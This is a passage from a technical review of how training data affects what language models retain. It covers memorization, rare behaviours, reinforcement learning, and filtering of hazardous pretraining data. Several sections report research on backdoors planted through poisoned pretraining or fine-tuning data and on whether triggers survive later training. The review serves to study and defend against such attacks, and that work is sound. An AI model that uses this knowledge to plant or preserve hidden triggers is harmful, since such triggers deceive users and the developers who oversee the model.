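Bordt and colleagues found that a small model forgot test questions faster than this product shrank, so they use the product as a rough upper limit on what a model retains. From it, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40 percent of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10 percent. The Llama estimate assumes a typical value of *λ*, and neither estimate comes from testing what the finished model remembers.

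Weight decay explains only part of the forgetting in Hubble. With the learning rates and weight decay Wei and colleagues report, roughly 35 to 55 percent of each update from the first quarter of training would remain at the end of the run. The model still lost the texts, so later updates must have overwritten much of what was left.

Those later updates have to come from new text. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on test questions early in a long run. After a further 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, even 144 copies gave no advantage. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete. A developer who repeats the corpus for several epochs should therefore expect less forgetting than these single-pass experiments suggest, even if the sensitive text does not appear again.

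Backdoors also fade. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. Two versions worked almost perfectly at the start. One of them weakened faster at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures and draw no general rule from them.

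### Text that only seems forgotten

A model that fails to recite a passage may still have memorized it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that apparently appeared only once, early in the training of two models, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Amber. They chose passages that were hard to compress, because private information is more likely to be like this than to follow a repeated pattern. They prompted the models with 32 tokens from each passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens they generated into the original text.

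The models never memorized the vast majority of these passages. For the others, the number of edits went up and down between checkpoints with no overall trend. The Pythia model got some passages almost entirely wrong at step 10,000, then completed them nearly correctly within the next 10,000 steps, apparently without seeing them again.

To find out whether the earlier checkpoint already held these passages, Duan and colleagues added a little random noise to all of its parameters, repeated this 200 times and kept the best completion. This recovered many of the passages that the model would later recite, but not passages that it had never memorized or had not yet seen. Drawing 200 completions from the unaltered model did not recover the hidden passages. These passages also had a lower loss than forgotten ones, so an auditor can look for them without changing the parameters.

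Some of these passages may have been less rare than they seemed. The researchers discarded a passage if another text shared 30 consecutive tokens with it, but this rule misses near-copies with frequent small changes. Their examples include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer. The model's incorrect completions of the chat reply read like other versions of the same message. Huang and colleagues found that most of the passages Pythia had seemingly memorized from very few exposures were templates or had near-copies that earlier counts missed, and the same could be true here.

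An auditor should check the loss on a text before concluding that the model has forgotten it. Wei and colleagues measured loss on the passages in their timing experiment, which strengthens their finding that the model forgot the first-quarter texts. But they report averages over many passages, which could hide a few that the model still remembers.

### Choosing a measure

The developer who moves from 1 trillion to 5 trillion tokens without changing the model's size should count the 200 copies as about 40 when predicting memorization. If the model also becomes five times larger, it is safer to keep the figure at 200. For poisoned documents that plant a backdoor, the developer should use 200 in both cases. This advice assumes that the copies are spread throughout training, and most of the evidence comes from far smaller models and corpora.

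| Case | Quantity to use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A passage, when only the corpus grows | Share | Experiments with up to 8 billion parameters |
| A passage, when model and corpus grow together | Number of copies | Experiments on test questions with up to 1.6 billion parameters |
| A fact, in a model of fixed size | Share, compared with the threshold frequency | Experiments on invented biographies with up to 6.9 billion parameters |
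| A backdoor planted in pretraining | Number of poisoned documents | Experiments on simple backdoors with up to 13 billion parameters |
| A backdoor planted in fine-tuning | Number of poisoned examples, which varies with the behaviour | Experiments with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Text that appears only early in training | Amount of fresh text after the last copy, relative to model size | Experiments with up to 7 billion parameters |
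| Text that appears only near the end | Number of copies, each worth more than usual | One experiment with 1 billion parameters, which did not separate lateness from closer spacing |
| A passage that the model saw but cannot recite | Its loss, compared with the loss on similar unseen passages | Experiments with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which may include undetected near-copies |

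## Predicting which rare behaviours survive training

The number of copies of a text or fact, its share of the training data and when it appears in training help to predict whether a model will keep it. Behaviours need a separate forecast because a finished model can lack a rare behaviour for three reasons. It may never have learned the behaviour, it may have learned it but lost it to a competing pattern during pretraining, or post-training may have removed it. A test of the finished model can give the same result in each case, but the remedies differ. Adding examples to the corpus might help a model that never learned the behaviour, while a model that lost it in post-training needs different post-training.

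### A rule that a model learned and then lost

Li and Sreedhar observed a model that, during pretraining, stopped following the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". They trained models with 11.5 million parameters and regularly tested them on openings such as "Sue cried because". An answer counted as correct if the model gave "she" a higher probability than "he". This opening is a *conflict* item, because the rule calls for "she" but "he" is more common overall. "Tom cried because" is a control item, because the rule and the overall frequency both favour "he".

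One model trained on web text got 94 percent of new conflict items right by step 925. By about step 3,500 of 4,400, its score had fallen to near zero, although the mix of training text had not changed and still contained evidence for the rule. The model still got every control item right, so it could complete the sentence, but it now preferred "he" for girls as well as boys. Li and Sreedhar call this *natural ungrokking*, after "grokking", in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples. The change did not show in the loss curve, presumably because such pronouns make up very little of the text.

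The researchers also tracked the margin between the rule and the competing pattern, which is the average over many openings of

log *p*(she) − log *p*(he).

The margin is the log of the ratio of the model's probability for "she" to its probability for "he", so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. It is zero when the two words are equally likely and negative when "he" is more likely. In the two web runs where this measure was reliable, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. This timing is weak evidence about the cause of the collapse, since accuracy depends on the same two probabilities. But the margin changes gradually, so a developer could use it to detect that a rule is weakening while accuracy is still high.

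In models that kept the rule, a simple classifier could identify the gender of the name from the internal state at the point where the model predicts the pronoun. By the end of training on web text, the classifier did little better than chance, apparently because the model had stopped carrying that information forward to the pronoun.

The runs that kept the rule were those with more frequent supporting cases in their training data. All nine models trained on TinyStories, where such cases are common, kept the rule. None of the nine models trained on web text met the 80 percent standard for keeping it, though one finished at 77 percent. The amount of unique training text affected how far accuracy fell but never whether a model kept the rule.

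### Removing support and adding it

TinyStories and the web corpus differ in many ways besides their pronouns, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of support. Li and Sreedhar therefore made five versions of TinyStories, changing "an" to "a" before words that start with a vowel at a different rate in each, and trained three new models on each version.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Cases for the rule per case against it | Final accuracy |
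|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on unrelated rules stayed within 5 percentage points of its original level, so the edits had not damaged the models generally. A similar experiment with the pronoun rule gave a compatible result. Changing 44 percent of the supporting pronouns, which left about as many examples for the rule as against it, did not eliminate the rule in any of three runs, but changing all of them eliminated it in every run.

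Li and Sreedhar warn that a data filter could keep a model from learning a rare rule by reducing the number of examples that support it. Their experiment is harsher than filtering, because each edit turns an example that supports the rule into one that contradicts it, while a filter only removes the example. They also cite earlier studies in which models learned a grammatical construction even though researchers had removed the direct evidence for it.

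Adding supporting examples to web text did not make the pronoun rule survive training. The researchers mixed in documents that paired girls' names with "she" and boys' names with "he", then trained new models. At the largest dose, supporting examples were three times as frequent as in TinyStories, yet no model passed both the conflict and the control tests at the end of training. For the added names, supporting cases outnumbered opposing ones by 37 to 1 at the smallest dose and by more than 10,000 to 1 at the largest, compared with 7.9 to 1 in TinyStories, where the rule survives.

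Poor timing does not seem to explain the failure. When the researchers put all the extra documents before the point where the rule usually collapsed, one of three models reached 100 percent while the documents were appearing in training, but lost the rule after they stopped.

This result does not show that losing the rule is permanent, because each model trained from scratch on the edited text and none was taught the rule again after losing it. The added documents used different names from the test to prevent the models from memorizing the answers. The models may have learned the right pronouns for the added names without extending the rule to others. A developer who adds thousands of examples of a behaviour in one narrow setting could have the same problem.

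Support frequency is also more useful for ranking rules by risk than for setting a cut-off. Before looking at the counts, Li and Sreedhar predicted that the ratio of supporting to competing evidence would determine which rules survived in the web corpus. Both of their specific predictions about the ranking failed, partly because the counter missed most of the girls' names there.

Chance also affects when a model learns a behaviour. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares five Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, each in ten versions with different random starting values. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at times that varied with the starting values. A model may therefore have learned a rule by step 10,000 in one run but not in another.

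### Why larger models keep rare skills

Larger models were less likely to lose the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Every model learned the rule early. The smaller ones then lost it, the smallest most completely, but Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more showed no such collapse. A much larger commercial model is therefore unlikely to lose this rule, though it might still lose rarer ones.

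*Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang and colleagues, offers an explanation. They analysed simple networks that learn several tasks at once and have room for a limited number of features, meaning patterns that help with a task. As in the knapsack argument for facts, the best such network keeps whatever reduces the average error most. These are the features with the highest *utility*, which is

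utility = frequency of the task × reduction in that task's error.

Suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the examples and a rare one 1 percent, and that each task's *j*th feature reduces its error by 1/*j*². The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.012, and its tenth has 0.0099. The network therefore keeps nine features of the common task before any of the rare one, so it needs room for ten features to keep the rare task's best. If the rare task were ten times rarer, the network would need room for 32.

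A small network can fail to learn a rare task even when it has enough capacity, because it forgets the task between examples. Its errors on common tasks stay large and keep causing large updates. A larger network learns the common tasks so well that their updates become small, so what it learns from the rare examples can accumulate.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two artificial tasks that used 100 random tokens as symbols. In one, the model had to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and in the other, it had to add them like hours on a clock. Examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones, and could solve examples they had not seen.

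The spacing of examples also affected learning when their overall frequency was the same. Models learned the comparison task less well from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example in every batch. In the simpler experiments, long gaps impaired learning far more in narrow networks than in wide ones. A developer should therefore check whether the evidence for a behaviour comes from one source that training reaches only occasionally.

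The researchers then measured whether updates from ordinary text affected the parts of the model that handled the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, these updates were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve the task. In a 20-million-parameter model, they often pushed strongly along that direction by chance, which masked the signal from the rare examples. The experiments did not include language models above 4 billion parameters, or small ones trained for much longer than usual. In the simple networks, training for up to ten times longer did not help.

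### What reinforcement learning can amplify

A behaviour can survive pretraining but appear so rarely in the model's output that users hardly ever see it. Reinforcement learning might make it common, but only if the model produces it often enough to earn rewards. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model must produce such a behaviour, using an artificial world where they controlled the entire pretraining corpus.

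The models played text puzzles. In a typical one, the player faces a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of games, however, the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt looks the same either way. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*).

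The probability is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability exceeds 44 percent, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers wrote 9 million games in which a scripted player switched tools with these probabilities. Models with 10.7 million parameters learned to imitate the player, switching 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. Reinforcement learning then lowered the first figure to 10 percent and raised the second to 77 percent. In both cases it made the models choose the action that earned more reward more often, rather than simply strengthening the most familiar action.

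The outcome was different when the corpus rarely showed the switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often it appeared after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. At 1 in 23, nine out of ten runs learned to switch when the model practised in small groups of attempts. At 1 in 232 or less, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning also reduced the small probability the model gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

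Most runs learned to switch tools after a failure in all nine tested pairings of obstacle and tool, or in none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch in all nine, 138 in none, and 19 in some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of changing tools after failure. A forecast should therefore count successes across all the situations that call for the same skill.

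The number of *successful groups* predicted which runs would learn. The method gives the model several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. A group in which every attempt fails has no such attempts, so it teaches nothing. If *q* is the chance that one attempt switches in time and wins, a group of *N* attempts has a probability of

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

of containing at least one success. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. About 35 gave even odds of learning the switch, 10 gave a one-in-ten chance, and 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance.

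Suppose *q* is 1 percent when the lock has changed and zero otherwise, and a run has 102,400 attempts. With groups of 16, the run covers 6,400 problems, about 320 of which have a changed lock. Each of those 320 groups has a 15 percent chance of containing a success, so the expected number of successful groups is about 48. With groups of 256, the run covers only 400 problems, about 20 of which have a changed lock, so the expected number of successful groups is at most 20. Both runs have about 51 expected successful attempts, but with groups of 256 they are concentrated in fewer groups. In the actual experiment, nine of ten runs with groups of 16 learned the switch, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

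A behaviour that is too rare to be learned with one training budget may be learned with a larger one. When the researchers trained models four or eight times as much at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the number the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original budget.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this artificial world. A lower learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the researchers could not run the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model because that model did not play whole games reliably. The count of successful groups is more likely to carry over to other settings than the threshold.

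Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also found that reinforcement learning needs a minimum of earlier exposure. They trained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as ones about zoo animals or schoolteachers. For one type of story, pretraining included only the simplest problems. Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models harder problems of that type when the simple ones made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, but succeeded at 1 percent. In their 10-billion-token corpus, 1 percent is 100 million tokens, which is hardly rare by the standards of the web. They kept the amount of reinforcement learning fixed, so more of it might have lowered the threshold.

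Even a common behaviour can disappear if another earns more reward. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning amplified one mode of the pretraining mixture and suppressed the others in models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Developers therefore cannot assume that a behaviour will survive just because the reward does not penalize it.

### Whether planted behaviours survive post-training

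*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive the stages of post-training before reinforcement learning. The team trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the user's prompt after a trigger, and favouring one product or false claim in comparisons. The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. Later work on backdoors found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the data.

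Only one behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not persist. Post-trained models with this backdoor were not consistently less safe than clean models. But the trigger still changed their output, often making it incoherent, so post-training had not fully restored normal behaviour.

One possible reason is that safety training includes harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them, which directly opposes this backdoor. Ordinary example conversations do not contain the trigger for gibberish, so they do little to train that behaviour away. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models had too little training to learn such a complex behaviour properly.

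*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning on examples that included refusals. Later training on clean pairs of harmless and harmful answers deactivated the backdoor, which is consistent with the idea of direct opposition. However, the backdoor in the earlier experiment was planted at a different time and did something different, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference matters.

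A behaviour may also be hard to see before post-training. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues found to survive later training, including reinforcement learning, barely appeared in the base model and emerged only after fine-tuning on example answers. Finding no harmful behaviour in the base model is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

Broad tendencies can persist without any trigger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on extra documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. They asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary base model chose the unsafe action 45 percent of the time. Extra documents about AIs behaving well reduced this to 9 percent, and documents about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51 percent.

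After identical post-training, the model trained on the good examples chose the unsafe action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the model trained on the bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A tendency in the base model can therefore persist, weaken or reverse after post-training.

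Adding the good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding ten times as many throughout. The evidence comes only from two-option questions and one training run per condition, with no reinforcement learning.

Later training stages can also damage skills that nobody meant to remove. In *ACLArena* (2026), a model was trained on different tasks in several stages, and each skill peaked at the stage that trained it. The model's score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6 when training moved on to online shopping, then recovered to 33.5 after the final stage. Its mathematics score fell from 25.8 to 6.0 and recovered only to 10.2. Testing only after the final stage would have missed both the peaks and the low points.

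### Making a forecast

Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. The competing pattern is to guess what the user meant and answer. To estimate support, the developer has people read 1,000 passages from the corpus in which someone makes an ambiguous request. The other person asks for clarification in 30 of them and answers without asking in the other 970. If ambiguous requests appear once every 50,000 tokens, the support frequency is about one case per 1.7 million tokens, and the competing pattern has 32 times as many cases.

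There is no published threshold for deciding from these numbers whether a behaviour will survive training. The developer can compare them with the support for other behaviours in the same corpus and see which of those an earlier model kept. It also helps to check whether the 30 cases come from many kinds of conversation or from a single customer-service site.

The developer then tests several checkpoints and measures the margin between asking and answering, with ambiguous requests as conflict items and clear requests as controls. Runs with different random starting values and at least two model sizes would help separate a real trend from chance.

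| Ambiguous requests | Clear requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learns to ask | It answers correctly | It never learned the behaviour |
| It learns to ask, then stops during pretraining | It still answers correctly | The competing pattern displaced the behaviour |
| It learns to ask, then stops during pretraining | It also gets worse at answering | It lost a broader ability, or the test is faulty |
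| It asks at the end of pretraining but not after a later stage | It still answers correctly | The later stage removed or suppressed the behaviour |

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can sample many responses from the model to estimate how often it asks a useful question that would earn a reward. If none appear in 3,000 samples, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 groups of eight attempts would contain about 80 successful groups. That is enough for nine in ten runs to learn the switch in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles. If the reward instead favours quick answers, training will probably make the questions rarer.

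The developer should repeat the tests after every stage of post-training. For an unwanted behaviour, the tests should include any suspected trigger phrases.

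## Filtering hazardous data and dealing with what the filter misses

Developers can filter the pretraining corpus to remove documents that would teach a model something hazardous, but every filter misses some.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons and tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used the biology section of WMDP, a public multiple-choice exam, as a proxy. Its questions cover topics such as virology and genetics that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. The exam comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and 66,360 on general biology, and the researchers used both sets as examples for the filter.

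The pipeline starts with a keyword list. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extract specialized terms from 15,231 of the hazard-related papers, then check that each term was relevant on its own. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, leaving 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. This step needs only a text search, and it cleared 91.6 percent of the web documents.

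The remaining documents can go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the pipeline removes a document if any piece scores above a low threshold of 0.0105 (about 1 percent).

The models were trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion midtraining tokens with more academic text and practice questions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42 percent of the web documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 4.96 percent, so the two filters differ only in the last eleventh of training. The researchers also trained models with the classifier in both stages, and in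 the first stage only.

Using the classifier in both stages added 0.83 percent to the compute for training the model. About half of that increase came from writing extra examples for the classifier. The weak filter added 0.61 percent.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25 percent on either biology test.

| Filter on web text | Filter in midtraining | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
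|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. Such shortcuts are common in the full exam, where always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. In the test with hidden options, the researchers compare the probabilities the model separately gives to each answer.

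When the answer options were hidden, all four filters brought the model down to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at spotting plausible options. Extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the lower scores.

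General ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering helps. The four filters' results in the table are also too similar to show which is best.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that a few examples in the prompt could still lead them to give harmful answers. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop from text that no filter would remove.

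### How many documents get through

*Precision* is the fraction of removed documents that are unwanted. On a test set of 30,330 documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. It caught about 10,600 of the 10,809 hazardous documents but also flagged about 13,500 harmless ones.

Both figures depend on the test set. The web pages in it all came from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so they cannot be used to measure what the list misses. The other hazardous documents were scientific papers, or rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles. The 98 percent recall therefore measures how well a list of scientific terms catches scientific papers and text derived from them. Nobody measured the list's recall on forum posts or video transcripts.

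Precision was probably lower in the real corpus, where hazardous documents are rarer. The keyword list flagged 8.42 percent of web documents. Raising the classifier's threshold to 0.5 left only 0.94 percent flagged. If that is close to the true share of hazardous documents, about one in nine documents that the strong filter removed was hazardous.

Recall can be turned into an estimate of how many statements of a fact survive. Suppose that a filter has a recall of *r*, that *n* documents state the fact, and that the filter misses each one independently. On average, *n*(1 − *r*) documents remain, and the chance that at least one remains is

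1 − *r*^*n*.

The table applies this to a recall of 98 percent.

| Documents that state the fact | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 200 | Almost 100% |

To leave an average of one document out of 1,000, the filter would need a recall of 99.9 percent.

One surviving document will rarely teach a model a fact. Well-known facts are the greater problem, because a filter with 98 percent recall cuts the frequency of every fact by a factor of 50, and well-known facts can still be frequent enough to learn. A fact that appears a million times in a trillion tokens would appear 20,000 times after filtering, or once per 50 million tokens. In the earlier illustration of threshold frequencies, a 1-billion-parameter model needed one appearance per 20 million tokens and a 10-billion-parameter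 model needed one per 280 to 380 million. The filter would therefore stop the smaller model from learning the fact, but not the larger one. By Gu and colleagues' formula, making a model 21 to 30 times larger lowers its threshold by a factor of 50, which cancels the filter's effect.

### Why misses cluster

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but the documents a filter misses tend to have something in common. An English keyword list will find few matches on a Korean page. It may also miss a scanned table with misread letters, or an account that describes a technique in everyday words. If all the documents that state a fact are of one such kind, nearly all of them will get through the filter, even when its overall recall is 98 percent.

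In the extreme case, the 50 documents that state a fact are near-copies of a single page, and the filter catches all of them or none. An average of one document still survives, but the chance that any survive falls from 64 percent to 2 percent. If the filter misses them, however, the model gets 50 exposures to the same text, which may be enough for it to recite the page.

A filter can also do well on a test and badly on the corpus. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for all the methods except a search for hazardous names. On test documents written by a language model, the highest score was 0.96, from a large model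 given written instructions on what to flag. A small model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

Running the large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used it only to double-check documents that the small model had flagged. This combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it, and the small model worked better alone. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test.

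A developer should therefore estimate the filter's recall separately for each language and document type. A more direct check is to choose some facts the filter should remove and count how many statements of each remain in the filtered corpus.

### Whether larger models need better filters

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If a corpus grows tenfold and the share of hazardous documents stays the same, a filter with the same recall misses ten times as many of them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger models therefore need more accurate filters, based on the finding that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

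But poisoned documents differ from those a filter misses. An attacker who plants 250 documents puts the same trigger and response in each, so the model trains on one simple pattern 250 times. If a filter misses 250 virology papers, they might contain thousands of separate facts, most of which appear once or twice. The poisoning result would apply more closely if the missed documents were near-copies or all stated the same fact.

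The experiments on facts support the argument better. Larger models can learn rarer facts and forget more slowly, so they should learn more from the same number of documents that the filter misses. This is still an inference, because none of those experiments used a filter.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering across the widest range of model sizes. The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and compared them with models trained only on general text and virology.

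To measure the effect, Roland and colleagues calculated what fraction of its training the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's loss. On the removed subjects, this fraction fell as models grew, while on general text it stayed close to 1. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which the filtered text also teaches, while a larger model also learns the subject itself, which requires the removed documents.

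The filter in these experiments had accurate labels for every document, so there were no misses to study. The result therefore does not test the argument for better filters, although it seems to contradict it. The larger filtered model may also know more about the subject than a smaller one, even though the gap between it and its unfiltered counterpart is wider.

Roland and colleagues tested an incomplete filter at one model size, 800 million parameters. With labels for only half the data, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85 percent of its training. A filter that misses half the documents is therefore almost useless, but this test does not show how the effect of a 2 percent miss rate changes with model size.

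In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review the risks from models that anyone can download. They consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also leave open whether a model could work out something hazardous from documents that are each harmless. There is some evidence of this in image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained only on images a filter had rated safe still produced unsafe ones, 15.3 percent of the time in one test. A majority vote rated only 1.0 percent of the 7.85 million images in the main training set unsafe. The paper concludes that the filter's misses can't explain the result and that the models combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. A language model can't reconstruct an arbitrary fact like a birth date this way, but it might be able to infer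 a scientific procedure from general principles.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and a document filter has to keep or discard all of it. A model can learn from even short passages. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, some of which quoted a little French, and found that it had picked up basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this result as one reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine from a model's knowledge while keeping biology.

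To label tokens, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a language model's internal state into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They picked 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded much more strongly than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens where at least one of these features was active, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, not only "catheter".

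Labelling an entire corpus like this would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier flagged. In *loss masking*, the tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, which hides the medical content completely but leaves gaps in sentences.

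In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same reduction in medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both factors increased with model size.

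These factors are easier to interpret as model sizes. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. After token removal, it was comparable to one with about 21 million. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the factor of 7,000 seems to rely on extrapolation.

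The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. The models trained with token filtering usually gave false or irrelevant written answers to users' health questions. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models were still easy to train to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, while the one trained with document filtering also refused many ordinary requests.

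Rathi and Radford also flipped some labels at random to test how labeling errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, but this lowered general performance. Random flips are independent errors, so this experiment does not test what happens when a filter misses every document of one kind.

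They caution that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a hazardous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters.

Another limitation is that the classifier looks for tokens about medicine, which may not be the ones a model learns medicine from. *Data attribution* estimates each token's influence on what the model learns. *Bergson* (2026), a report on data attribution software, describes a test on one of the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance models. The software's developers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the hazard-related papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on the biology exam. Retraining without the most influential 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on the exam by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent.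 The test did not compare attribution with an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show which would make the better filter.

### Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parameters

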